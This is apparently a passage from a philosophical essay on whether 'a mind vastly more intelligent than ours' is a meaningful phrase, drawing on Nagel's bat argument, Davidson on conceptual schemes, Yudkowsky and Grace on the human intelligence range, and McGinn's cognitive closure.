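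Human history is better evidence against Vinding than the imaginary chimpanzee is. His examples of changes from zero to one did not all happen at once. People talked for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote, and modern science is only a few centuries old. A storyteller 20,000 years ago could have said that speech was the one great step and that only better storytelling remained, but writing and physics were still to come. The same history partly supports Vinding, though. As he points out, much of the change happened between early and modern humans, and people with the same kind of brain invented both writing and physics. Further steps of that size may not require a new kind of mind either.

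Some abilities of computers might be another change from zero to one. Genewein and colleagues note that people can copy an AI system's program and memory perfectly. A thousand copies could therefore start work with everything the original had learned. Humans can't copy their own knowledge this way and have to teach every child from the beginning. Nobody knows whether this kind of copying would matter as much as language did. One participant in the forum discussion suspects that passing on knowledge much better than we do might make less difference than being able to pass it on at all.

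### Which difference to extend

Humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways, and taking each difference a step further leads to a different kind of higher mind. Similarly, the number that comes after "2, 4" is 6 if the rule is to add two, 8 if it is to double, and 16 if it is to square.

The simplest difference between chimpanzee and human brains is size. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a brain three times as large as ours would weigh about four kilograms. Elephants have brains of about five kilograms, so people can't mean brain size alone when they speak of intelligence vastly exceeding ours.

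Vinding reports three other main differences between individual humans and chimpanzees: we can learn language, we are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and we cooperate more within our own groups. A further step in social learning might produce a mind that could master surgery after watching one operation. A further step in cooperation might produce a society of a million machines that never came into conflict, though each was no more intelligent than an average clerk. There may be no further step for language, since a mind either has a language that can express complex ideas or doesn't.

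Improving one ability might even weaken another. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that humans think in abstractions because we communicate slowly. You can't describe everything you saw on a walk, so you have to decide what mattered and summarise it. A machine that could transmit the whole experience would have less need to summarise and might never become good at it. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI models at least some of our abstractions, but they don't know whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, a mind could be as far ahead of us in communication as we are ahead of chimpanzees and still be worse than us at finding general laws.

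One could require a mind to exceed us in memory, planning, social learning, cooperation and every other ability that comes in degrees, each by at least as much as we exceed chimpanzees. Such a mind would count as vastly more intelligent on any reading based on these abilities, so the phrase would have at least one clear case, provided that we could compare the sizes of these gaps.

The strange intelligences that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe would be much harder to classify. Such a machine would be far ahead of us in some of the ways that we are ahead of chimpanzees and behind us in others. So even if we knew everything it could do, there might be no fact about whether its intelligence exceeded ours as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees.

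### From the village idiot to Einstein

A well-known picture replaces all these differences with a single line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein stand near the left end of a line that continues a long way to the right. The distance between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on this line. Yudkowsky thinks we usually imagine that intelligence runs from one to the other because we deal socially only with humans. Vinding describes a version with numbers, in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. A future AI might then score many hundreds of points more.

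Yudkowsky measures the distance in "brain designs". He points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A chimpanzee has them too, so this list of parts doesn't put it any further from Einstein than the village idiot is. Counting differences in DNA does put the chimpanzee further away, since two people's DNA differs at about one letter in a thousand and a human's differs from a chimpanzee's at about one in eighty. But the number of differing letters is a poor guide to their effect on intelligence. A change of one letter in a single gene can cause phenylketonuria in a child who inherits it from both parents, and without treatment the child will usually develop a severe intellectual disability.

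Yudkowsky also says that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the two are close in intelligence. Someone who knows no Chinese may not be able to tell a fluent speaker from a second-year student.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. He and Yudkowsky may have had different quantities in mind. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, so he belongs near the village idiot if the line represents the design of brains. But most people could not have discovered general relativity in a thousand years, so he belongs far to the right if the line represents achievements in physics.

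Vinding tests the picture with chess ratings. A beginner's Elo rating is around 300, more than 2,500 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated about 3,600, or about 700 points above that peak. On these estimates, human players span most of the range between a beginner and the best possible player.

This example calls for caution. Stockfish is already rated that high among chess programs, so the estimate of the limit may be too low. Much of a beginner's disadvantage comes from lack of practice, though many people play for decades without getting near Carlsen's level. Science may also have a much higher ceiling than chess, or none at all.

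In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), a post for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will pass through the human range almost instantly. Some people infer from the picture that it will, reasoning that if the least and the most able humans have nearly the same brains, an AI as capable as the least able human must be very close to surpassing Einstein. Grace's counterexample is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. You could repair one of these in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour still has much of that work to do, and might be two centuries away from a rocket car.

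The most intelligent humans may likewise have working versions of a design that is slightly damaged in everyone else. Grace suggests that harmful mutations could cause much of the variation in human intelligence. New mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so people would vary whether it was easy or hard to design a better brain. She also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI has long been more capable than a dead brain, and nobody took that as a sign that it was about to overtake living people.

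The slow progress of computer chess supports her. According to Vinding, more than four decades passed between the first computer that could beat a novice and the one that beat Kasparov, and computing power increased about a millionfold in that time. So two minds can be similar in design even when it is slow and difficult to get from one's level of performance to the other's. Anyone who draws them close together on a line has to specify whether the distance represents the difference in their design or the difficulty of getting from one level to the other.

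### Room above humans

If Grace's explanation of human differences is correct, it is also a reason to think that humans are not at the top of the range of possible intelligence. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, so a person with none might be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, even with the same brain design. Grace thinks that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but she doesn't regard the similarity of human brains as evidence for it.

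Hutter finds no good arguments that humans are close to the top of the possible range for biological minds, let alone for minds in general. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms. The difference in each case isn't just speed, even if we can't say exactly what it is. He thinks it plausible that the series could continue above us. The series alone is fairly weak evidence, though, because the most intelligent species on any planet could draw up a similar list with itself at the top, even if it had reached the limit of possible intelligence.

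Biology provides a stronger reason, because some of the limits on human brains have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. Computers don't have these limits. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to what physics allows. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving at or near the human level, at least if we count the combined intelligence of many systems.

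Hutter doubts that humans are already nearly as good as possible at achieving goals, but he admits that he can't rule it out. Behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once people understood its goal. Most of the reasons for expecting that intelligence could exceed ours concern size, energy and speed, so they are better evidence that a mind could have more of what we have than that it could have something we lack completely.

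The comparison with chimpanzees can thus give us reason to believe that a mind could rank above ours, but it doesn't determine what that mind would be like or how far ahead it would be. Suppose the chimpanzee that compared itself with an ant had guessed instead that another animal might one day surpass chimpanzees in a similar way. It would have been right that a higher mind was possible, but it could not have worked out from the comparison that the new animal would do algebra, or whether its lead would be just enough to make better termite sticks or enough to reach the moon.

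## What it is like to be another kind of mind

The chimpanzee in that example couldn't have imagined what it is like to do algebra either. We are presumably in the same position with higher minds, which might suggest that we don't know what we mean when we talk about one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) examined a similar problem about bats in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* His essay is mainly about whether physical science can explain consciousness. In the preface to a reissue, Nagel (2024) notes that the bat was only a step in that argument, but it became the famous part.

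### Nagel's bat

According to Nagel, an organism is conscious if and only if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". He calls this the *subjective character* of experience. You have such experience when you taste a lemon, for example, while the lemon presumably has none. The English phrase is slightly misleading, because when Nagel asks what it is like to be a bat, he means how it is for the bat, not what the bat's experience resembles.

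Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences. People are less sure about wasps or flounders. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They shriek and use the echoes to tell the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as we can by sight. Nagel thinks none of our senses works like this, and he sees no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

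If you imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, you learn only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. We imagine things using our own experiences as material, and Nagel thinks we can't arrive at the bat's experiences by adding to ours, subtracting from them or altering them. Even if you were gradually turning into a bat, nothing in your present make-up would let you imagine how the later stages would feel.

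We are left with what Nagel calls a "schematic conception" of the bat's experience. We can say that bats use sonar to perceive the three-dimensional space in front of them, and that they feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. We can describe these general kinds of experience, but we don't know what they are like for the bat.

Nagel explains the difficulty by connecting experience with a point of view. He means a type of point of view that similar creatures share, not one private to an individual. I can understand your headache because I have had headaches. The less a creature resembles me, the less I can understand its experiences in this way. The same difficulty arises between some people. Nagel says he can't conceive of the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably can't conceive of his.

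A Martian without eyes could never know how lightning looks to us but could still learn everything about the electrical discharge. We get closer to what lightning really is by ignoring how it looks to humans. We can't study an experience this way, because how it seems to the creature having it is what we want to understand.

Sonar may be less alien than Nagel suggests. In *Human Echolocation*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon ask readers to hold the book in front of them, read a sentence aloud and notice whether they can hear where the book is. Nagel mentions in a footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he allows that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar. Our understanding of another creature's experience can therefore be partial, and a mind with no sense resembling any of ours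 would be harder to understand than a bat's.

### The Martian argument

Nagel argues that our failure to conceive of a bat's experience is poor evidence that the experience has no definite character. He imagines intelligent Martians, totally different from us, trying to work out what it is like to be human. They discover that we perceive things and have appetites, but their minds can't form any more detailed idea of our experiences. They might conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be us. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like. Coffee tastes different from tea, whether or not a Martian can conceive of either taste. When we think about bats, we are in much the same position as the Martians.

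Laurence BonJour's *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?* gives its Martian more information than Nagel's Martians have. BonJour looks at a green lawn and later at a red fire engine, while a Martian scientist records every physical fact about his brain. The Martian also experiences red and green, though perhaps when listening to music, and God tells the Martian that these are the two colours BonJour experienced. BonJour argues that the Martian still couldn't tell which colour he experienced on which occasion. In both stories there is a fact the Martians can't discover, but Nagel's lack the concepts they would need to describe our experiences, while BonJour's has the right concepts and doesn't know how to apply them.

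BonJour concludes that physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are, is false. Physicalists can reply that the Martian does know the fact, but under a physical description that it can't connect with the word "red". BonJour finds this reply implausible. But both sides can agree that he experienced green when he looked at the lawn and red when he looked at the fire engine, so the argument about meaning doesn't depend on whether physicalism is true.

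Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, separates three claims in Nagel's essay:

1. It is essential to every experience that there is something it is like to have it.
2. A radically different creature couldn't understand what the experience is like.
3. Nobody can observe an experience from the outside.

The examples of bats and Martians illustrate the second claim. Sundström thinks physicalists have decent answers to the second and third claims, but less convincing ones to the first.

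A claim about another mind can be determinate even when we can't know the details. "Sonar has a particular character for this bat" may be true although no human can ever say what that character is. Nagel also concludes, more broadly, that some facts may be impossible to express in human concepts.

The Martian argument removes a reason to doubt that bats have experiences, but it doesn't prove that they do. A Martian who couldn't conceive of a teapot's experiences would be right to conclude that the teapot has none. We need other evidence about bats, such as their behaviour, their nervous systems and their common ancestry with us. We might have less evidence about a higher mind, especially if it shared no ancestors with us and was physically very different.

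The argument also doesn't show that experiences can be ranked. Even if a Martian's experiences are as precise and detailed as ours, there may be no fact about whether they are "deeper" or "higher" than ours. Similarly, coffee and tea each have a definite taste, but that doesn't settle whether coffee tastes deeper than tea.

### What science can say about a bat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we can learn what it is like to be a bat. He suggests that we propose descriptions of the bat's experience and look for evidence against them. For example, we can reject the idea that a bat uses sonar to admire a distant mountain, because sonar works only at short range. We can also doubt that a bat's own shrieks constantly hurt its ears, because a muscle reduces its hearing at the moment of each shriek. If a description survives all such tests, Dennett thinks we should provisionally accept it.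 We treat other people's descriptions of their experiences in much the same way.

An obvious objection is that brains process a great deal of information unconsciously, so research of this kind might show what bats can't be conscious of without showing whether they are conscious of anything. Dennett replies that we shouldn't demand stronger evidence for bats than we do for other people. He also doubts that a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious states, even in humans. If he is right, our own experience may be less precise than Nagel's Martian argument assumes, though Martians who knew only that we have perceptions and appetites would still be missing a lot.

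In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), Kathleen Akins uses neuroscience to argue that bats may have no point of view. As Sean Allen-Hermanson describes her argument in his critique, *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Akins imagines a tiny pilot inside the bat who reads dials showing, for example, an insect's distance and direction, and moves the wings accordingly. Since a few simple rules could connect the dials directly to the wings, the bat doesn't need the pilot. It may not need an inner picture of a world of objects either, and Akins thinks that without one it may have no point of view.

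Allen-Hermanson replies that bats are more flexible than this. If a moth escapes at the last moment, the bat continues the attack as if it remembered what it was chasing, rather than starting its search again. When experimenters put an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their calls and flight paths, then later went back to normal, presumably because they had learned where the obstacle was. Bats can also see, and partly deafened bats avoided strings 2 millimetres thick by sight in dim light. So their eyes might give them a picture of lasting objects even if sonar alone did not.

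This dispute is about how to interpret experiments, and further experiments could make it more or less likely that a bat has a point of view. That gives some support to Dennett and Akins. In a second paper, *A bat without qualities?* (1993), Akins argues that we can't tell in advance what science will reveal about an alien point of view. If we feel sure that science could describe the shape of an experience but would leave out its "tone or shading", we felt that way before doing the research.

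Nagel ends his essay by proposing an *objective phenomenology*, a way of describing experiences to creatures that can't have them. It could begin with explaining sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel thinks that comparing red to the sound of a trumpet is little use, but that the structure of an experience may be easier to communicate. For example, one could explain that orange seems to lie between red and yellow, while no colour seems to lie between red and green in the same way. He expects such a description to still leave something out. In the 2024 preface, he says that people have misread him as putting consciousness beyond scientific understanding, when he meant that science needs new concepts.

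Nagel and Dennett agree that we could learn a good deal about a bat's experience, but they disagree about whether anything would remain unknown once we had learned everything we could from science. Allen-Hermanson considers the more modest part of Nagel's proposal uncontroversial. For instance, monkeys can't detect infrared light, so it can't make a difference to what they see.

We could study a higher mind in the same way. Researchers might find that it follows fifty conversations at once and confuses them about as rarely as we confuse red with green. We could understand that description without being able to imagine doing it ourselves.

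### Whether intelligence requires consciousness

If intelligence is defined by performance, claims about it don't depend on what it is like to be the mind in question. An experimenter can measure how far apart two wires must be for a bat to detect the gap, and compare the result with human eyesight, without knowing what it is like to use sonar. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both concern performance, so a machine could satisfy either one even if there were nothing it was like to be it.

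Nagel's account of consciousness allows for this possibility, since he says that robots could, as far as our concepts go, behave like people and experience nothing. In a footnote he adds that such robots may be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. But even if that's true, we couldn't discover it just by thinking about what "experience" means. Similarly, every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys".

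The statement that a superintelligence would have to be conscious can therefore mean two things. It may mean that nothing unconscious could perform so well. It may instead change the meaning of "intelligence", so that nothing unconscious could count as intelligent, however well it performed.

Akins's argument is closer to the first. Allen-Hermanson interprets her as assuming that a creature is conscious when information is widely available to it for reasoning and planning. If so, the abilities that make a highly flexible mind intelligent would probably also make it conscious. The reverse doesn't hold, since people feel themselves sneeze and sneezing requires no intelligence. Nagel speculates in a later essay, included in the reissue, that consciousness may be essential to explaining behaviour. On this view, the feeling of thirst itself makes you drink. He concedes that if physical causes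 alone explained drinking just as well, we wouldn't have enough reason to believe his theory.

John Searle is the best-known defender of the view that performance isn't enough for understanding. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, the man looks up the symbols and copies out the answers the book gives, and the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer wouldn't understand it just by running a program either. Some critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

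Searle also thinks that understanding has a felt side. In *Is there anything it is like to be a bat*, P. M. S. Hacker, a critic of this way of talking, quotes him as saying that there is something it is like to think that two plus two equals four. BonJour believes his argument about colours applies equally to the content of thoughts. Everyday experience offers some support. A news broadcast seems very different to someone who speaks the language than to someone who doesn't, though both hear the same sounds. A proof can also suddenly make sense on the fifth reading, although the words haven't changed.

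A feeling of understanding is not the same as understanding. Students often feel that they have understood a lecture and then can't do the exercises. A mathematician in dreamless sleep feels nothing, but we wouldn't say she has stopped understanding calculus until the morning. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could reply that she still understands it because she could think about it consciously if she woke up. This is reasonable, but it makes understanding an ability to have certain conscious thoughts rather than a feeling.

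Suppose a machine can explain any known theorem to any student, find the mistake in any faulty proof and use old results to solve new problems, all much better than any mathematician. If understanding is a kind of performance, the machine understands mathematics better than we do.

If understanding also requires consciousness, a conscious machine could understand more than we do because it performs better, but an unconscious one would understand nothing. "It understands mathematics better than we do" would still be determinate as long as there is a fact about whether the machine is conscious, but we might be unable to find out.

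The claim becomes much less clear if one mind's understanding can be greater than another's partly because of how it feels. We would then have to compare how understanding a theorem feels to us with how it feels to the machine. If those feelings were very different in kind, there might be no fact about which understanding was greater, even if each feeling was definite.

Someone who agrees with Searle could accept that a machine is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still deny that it understands anything. But they would have to decide that the machine was conscious before they could accept the popular explanation that a superintelligence would understand things no human does.

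### "More conscious"

In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that conscious states don't form a single scale, although doctors talk about levels of consciousness that run from coma to full wakefulness. They doubted that people could be ranked by how conscious they are, as they can be by age or height. For example, someone in a vivid dream may have much richer experiences than a lightly sedated patient, but the patient can squeeze a doctor's hand when asked and the dreamer can't. A single number for each wouldn't show this difference. The same objection applies to the idea, which people sometimes have, that a higher mind would be more conscious than we are.

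Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, make the same objection to ranking animals. They propose five dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal consciously perceives with a particular sense | Whether it can learn that a tone comes a second before a puff of air |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it feels things to be good or bad | Rats put up with more cold to get a sweeter drink |
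| Unity | Whether it has one perspective or several | Pigeons that learn a task with one eye sometimes can't do it with the other |
| Temporality | How far its experience is connected over time | Scrub-jays plan where to store food |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Magpies and chimpanzees have reportedly recognised marks on their bodies in a mirror |

Consciousness, like intelligence, has several dimensions, which rules out a complete ranking but not every comparison. Birch and colleagues say it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, because any single scale would neglect some of the dimensions. But they do compare species on the richness of their vision, which they divide into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. They say that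 a species ahead of another on all three has richer visual experiences overall.

Solving more problems clearly counts as being better at mathematics, but it would be harder to rank minds by consciousness as a whole. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than we do and less detailed experiences of sight, so neither species has richer perception in every sense. It is also unclear whether more unified experience counts as more conscious or less. An octopus's arms are partly independent of its brain, and Birch and colleagues raise the possibility that an octopus has as many as nine perspectives. Such an animal might be less conscious than one with a single perspective, or it might be several conscious subjects in one body.

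Performance is also weaker evidence of consciousness than of intelligence. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have *blindsight*: they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can use visual information from that part to guide their actions. An animal that responds to fine visual details might likewise be using information it doesn't consciously see. The test with the tone and the puff of air is meant to help with this problem, because humans seem to learn the connection only when they are conscious of both and of their order. Birch and colleagues consider success on this test some evidence of conscious perception, but not conclusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, uses the five dimensions to organise research, not as a validated measure of experience.

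The dimensions can also vary independently. The same review leaves open that an animal could feel something unpleasant without being able to reflect on that feeling. A higher mind might instead have a detailed awareness of itself but feel no pleasure or pain. Even if we knew that such a mind was far better than us at every cognitive task, there might be no fact about whether it was more conscious than a rat.

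## Thoughts that no human could think

Someone might define a higher mind as one that can think thoughts no human could ever think. This definition doesn't require ranking minds on a scale of performance or consciousness. We could no more understand some of the higher mind's thoughts than a dog could understand mortgages, however patiently anyone explained them. But nobody can give an example of such a thought, so the claim that a higher mind would have them may mean nothing.

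### What "could never think" means

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, calls a fact *ineffable* if we can neither think it nor say it. Many facts that we can never know are not ineffable. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, but anyone can think that it was odd. A mind that knew the answer would know more than we do without having a thought that we could not have.

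Other facts are too long to think or say. Hofweber's example is the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10^24 grains, there are about 5 × 10^47 distances. Each would be easy to state, but a person stating one per second since the Big Bang would have finished less than one part in 10^30 of the list. Hofweber calls such facts *de facto ineffable*. A *completely ineffable* fact is one that we couldn't think or say even with unlimited time and memory.

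The claim that a higher mind could think thoughts that are impossible for us therefore has a weak version and a strong one. On the weak version, some of its thoughts would be too long or complicated for us, like the list of distances. This clearly makes sense, but it describes a mind with more time and memory. On the strong version, we couldn't think those thoughts even with unlimited time and memory, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

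### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel defends the strong version. In his essay on bats, he begins with a milder example from mathematics. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor discovered that infinite collections come in different sizes and introduced *transfinite numbers* to measure them. Nagel thinks these numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone in the fourteenth century, before anyone had the concept. He then suggests that the structure of our minds might prevent us from forming the concepts that some facts require, even if our species lasted for ever.

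Nagel doubts that the existence of facts humans could never grasp would require some other being that could grasp them. A claim about higher minds does require such a being, because a fact that no possible mind could grasp gives no mind an advantage over us.

Nagel makes such a comparison between minds in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, and Edward (2009) reconstructs the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel argues against the view that everything that exists is something we could possibly conceive. "Possibly" includes what we could learn to conceive, so a snowfall counts even for someone who has never seen snow and may be unable to conceive of one now. "We" covers only minds that are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own, so defenders of the view cannot appeal to what we could conceive after a huge improvement to our brains. Nagel considers the view a form of *idealism*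 because it limits what exists to what human minds can conceive.

Nagel argues against this view by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They could never learn calculus, for example. If one of them said there was nothing such people couldn't understand, he would be wrong. Other beings might stand to us as we stand to these people, so we might be wrong to say the same about ourselves.

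An idealist can object that we have to use our own general ideas, such as existence and truth, even to say that some things are beyond us. The idealist adds that these general ideas apply only to things covered by our more specific ideas of what can exist or be true. Edward says the crucial step is the claim that if even one of our general concepts applies to something, then concepts within our reach can describe everything about it. The same claim is false of the permanent nine-year-olds. They know what "true" means, and it applies to the theorems of calculus, which they can't understand.

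In *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, the philosopher Alan Thomas (2018) calls Nagel's position "radical realism". On this view, it is a mistake to assume that we can know everything that is real.

Hofweber's *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis, part 2* (Blog of the APA, 2017) suggests why we might never have noticed a gap left by facts beyond our concepts, if there are any. Perhaps whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and whenever we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. Then ordinary inquiry would never lead us to anything we couldn't think. He compares our position to that of the integers, where someone who only adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers will never get a half.

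This hypothesis explains why the absence of gaps would be poor evidence that nothing is beyond us. It would also make a higher mind's extra thoughts less impressive, because the mind would never need them to explain an event that we can describe, and it could have them and still do no better than us on any test we could set.

### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of a mind whose concepts are completely different from ours. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which a mind makes sense of the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

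1. Two minds have different conceptual schemes only if they have languages that can't be translated into each other.
2. A mind with a completely different scheme would therefore have a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To count what it does as using a language, we would need a test of language that doesn't depend on translation.
4. The best available test is whether its sentences are largely true.
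5. We don't understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translating them.
6. Therefore we can't make sense of a completely different conceptual scheme.

A quicker way to reach the conclusion is to say that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson thinks this is true but doesn't want to assume it. He supports it by pointing out that speaking requires many precise beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how we could attribute such a specific belief to anyone without translating his words.

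For the fourth premise, Davidson considers what else might make something a language. People say that a language "organises" reality or experience, or that it "fits" the evidence. You can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, and if two languages arrange the same things, we can use those things to begin translating. As for fitting the evidence, Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence adds nothing to being true.

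The fifth premise relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. A good theory should give the conditions under which each sentence in a language is true. A theory of truth for German, written in English, should imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, so we can't write such a theory for a language we can't translate.

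This is the weakest premise. Davidson acknowledges that Tarski's test is not a definition of truth, though he thinks it embodies our best intuition about how the concept works. A language's sentences could be true even if we can't write a theory of truth for it. If Nagel's nine-year-olds applied the same test to a calculus textbook, they couldn't complete the second half of most of the statements it requires, but the theorems would still be true.

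Davidson also considers a chain of translations. Suppose the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto and we can't, but we can translate the language of Saturn. It is natural to imagine higher minds this way, with each one understanding the next but the last beyond our reach. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. That is a good reason to be cautious about their report, but it doesn't make the report meaningless. If our translations of the Saturnians had worked well for years on every other subject, it would be reasonable to believe their claim that they could translate the language of Pluto.

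### Partial failures of translation

Nagel's argument doesn't require a completely untranslatable language. His permanent nine-year-olds understand most of what other people say, including "it's raining" and "she lied to him", but some of it is beyond them. A higher mind could likewise share most of our concepts and have others that we could never acquire.

Davidson thinks we can make sense of a partial failure of translation if it is "local enough", because the sentences we can translate make it clear what we are failing to translate. But he concludes that partial failure supports the idea of different conceptual schemes no better than total failure does. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. He might have misjudged where the mast is, but more probably he uses "yawl" differently from us. We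 interpret people by assuming that they are right about most things, which Davidson calls *charity*. When they still disagree with us, he thinks no general principle settles whether they have different concepts or different beliefs. So we could never be in a position to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours.

This is convincing for sentences that we can translate but find surprising, but less convincing when the other mind has sentences we can't translate at all. Suppose engineers can translate 95 per cent of a machine's language. The machine correctly predicts, in words they understand, the day of every major earthquake, but its reasoning contains terms that none of them can learn. They would have good evidence that those terms mean something, mostly from the part of the language they share with the machine. Nagel's position therefore requires only a partial failure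 of translation.

The engineers would still have to distinguish what they haven't yet understood from what they never could understand. Davidson mentions relativity theory's new idea of simultaneity, which changed a whole science but could still be explained by one physicist to another. The machine's terms might also be new but explainable. If generations of bright students with good teachers failed to learn them, that would be evidence that they were beyond us. It wouldn't be proof, just as a chimpanzee's repeated failures don't prove that it lacks an ability.

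Thoughts would be harder to attribute to a mind that had nothing in common with ours. Hutter's imagined society of software minds, for example, might look like static from outside. Even someone who rejects Davidson's premise about truth would need some reason to say that the static contained thoughts, and that reason would be hard to find without interpreting at least some of the static.

### The child who can't follow the checkmate

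Edward defends Davidson against Nagel, who quotes Davidson's remarks about truth and translation as an example of idealism. Edward complains that Nagel never considers the reasons idealists give for the crucial step in their argument, including Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Explaining why it is natural to think that some truths are beyond us does not refute idealism, just as explaining why people believe in free will does not refute determinism.

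Edward is right that Nagel should have answered Davidson's reasons, but the example of the nine-year-olds does more than explain an intuition. An idealist who agrees that some truths are beyond the nine-year-olds has to say why the step fails for them but holds for us. Perhaps adult humans have passed some threshold, such as being able to carry out any computation, but that claim needs a separate argument.

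Edward's second objection is more original. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess watching a game. One player resigns, and the child asks why. The players show on the board that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward adds that the child *can* follow a checkmate in two. The longer explanation uses no word or concept that the child lacks, but it is too long for the child to follow. If the losing player always has 30 legal replies, a complete explanation of a checkmate in two covers 30 lines of play, and one of a checkmate in four covers 27,000. Real explanations are much shorter, because most replies are illegal or obviously hopeless, but the number of lines still grows quickly.

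So even if the idealist's crucial step is correct, and our concepts can describe everything that exists, some true descriptions may be too hard for us to understand. Edward concludes that Davidson need not be an idealist, because he can hold that every truth in any language can be translated into ours and still accept that we can't understand some of them. A higher mind could then write its best thoughts in plain English, and we would not understand them even though we knew every word.

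The example less clearly supports the strong version of the claim about higher minds. With a notebook and enough time, the child might check all 27,000 lines. If so, the explanation would be only de facto ineffable for the child, like the list of distances between grains of sand. Edward says that nothing the players try on the board helps, but he leaves open what about the child's mind causes the difficulty. Even after checking every line, the child might know *that* the checkmate works without seeing *why*. Whether that counts as being able to think the thought depends on how much "think" requires.

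### Cognitive closure

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property, and closed to a theory if they can't extend to an understanding of it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real.

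McGinn illustrates closure with a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours did, forming all its ideas by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could never think about molecules, because it can't perceive them. It could still notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. There is an ordinary explanation, which is that the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, but this mind could never understand it.

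He thinks we are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how it produces experience. We learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by perception, and he argues that neither can give us the concept of P. He also cites the long history of failure to explain consciousness, though he admits that it isn't conclusive.

Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor held earlier versions of this idea. Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He also suggests that the features that make a mind good at some tasks may make it bad at others. Fodor calls the mind's limitation *epistemic boundedness*. All three reason that the mind is a biological organ with a particular structure, so it would be surprising if it could understand everything. That is a good reason to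 doubt that our minds are unlimited, but not to think that any particular question lies beyond them.

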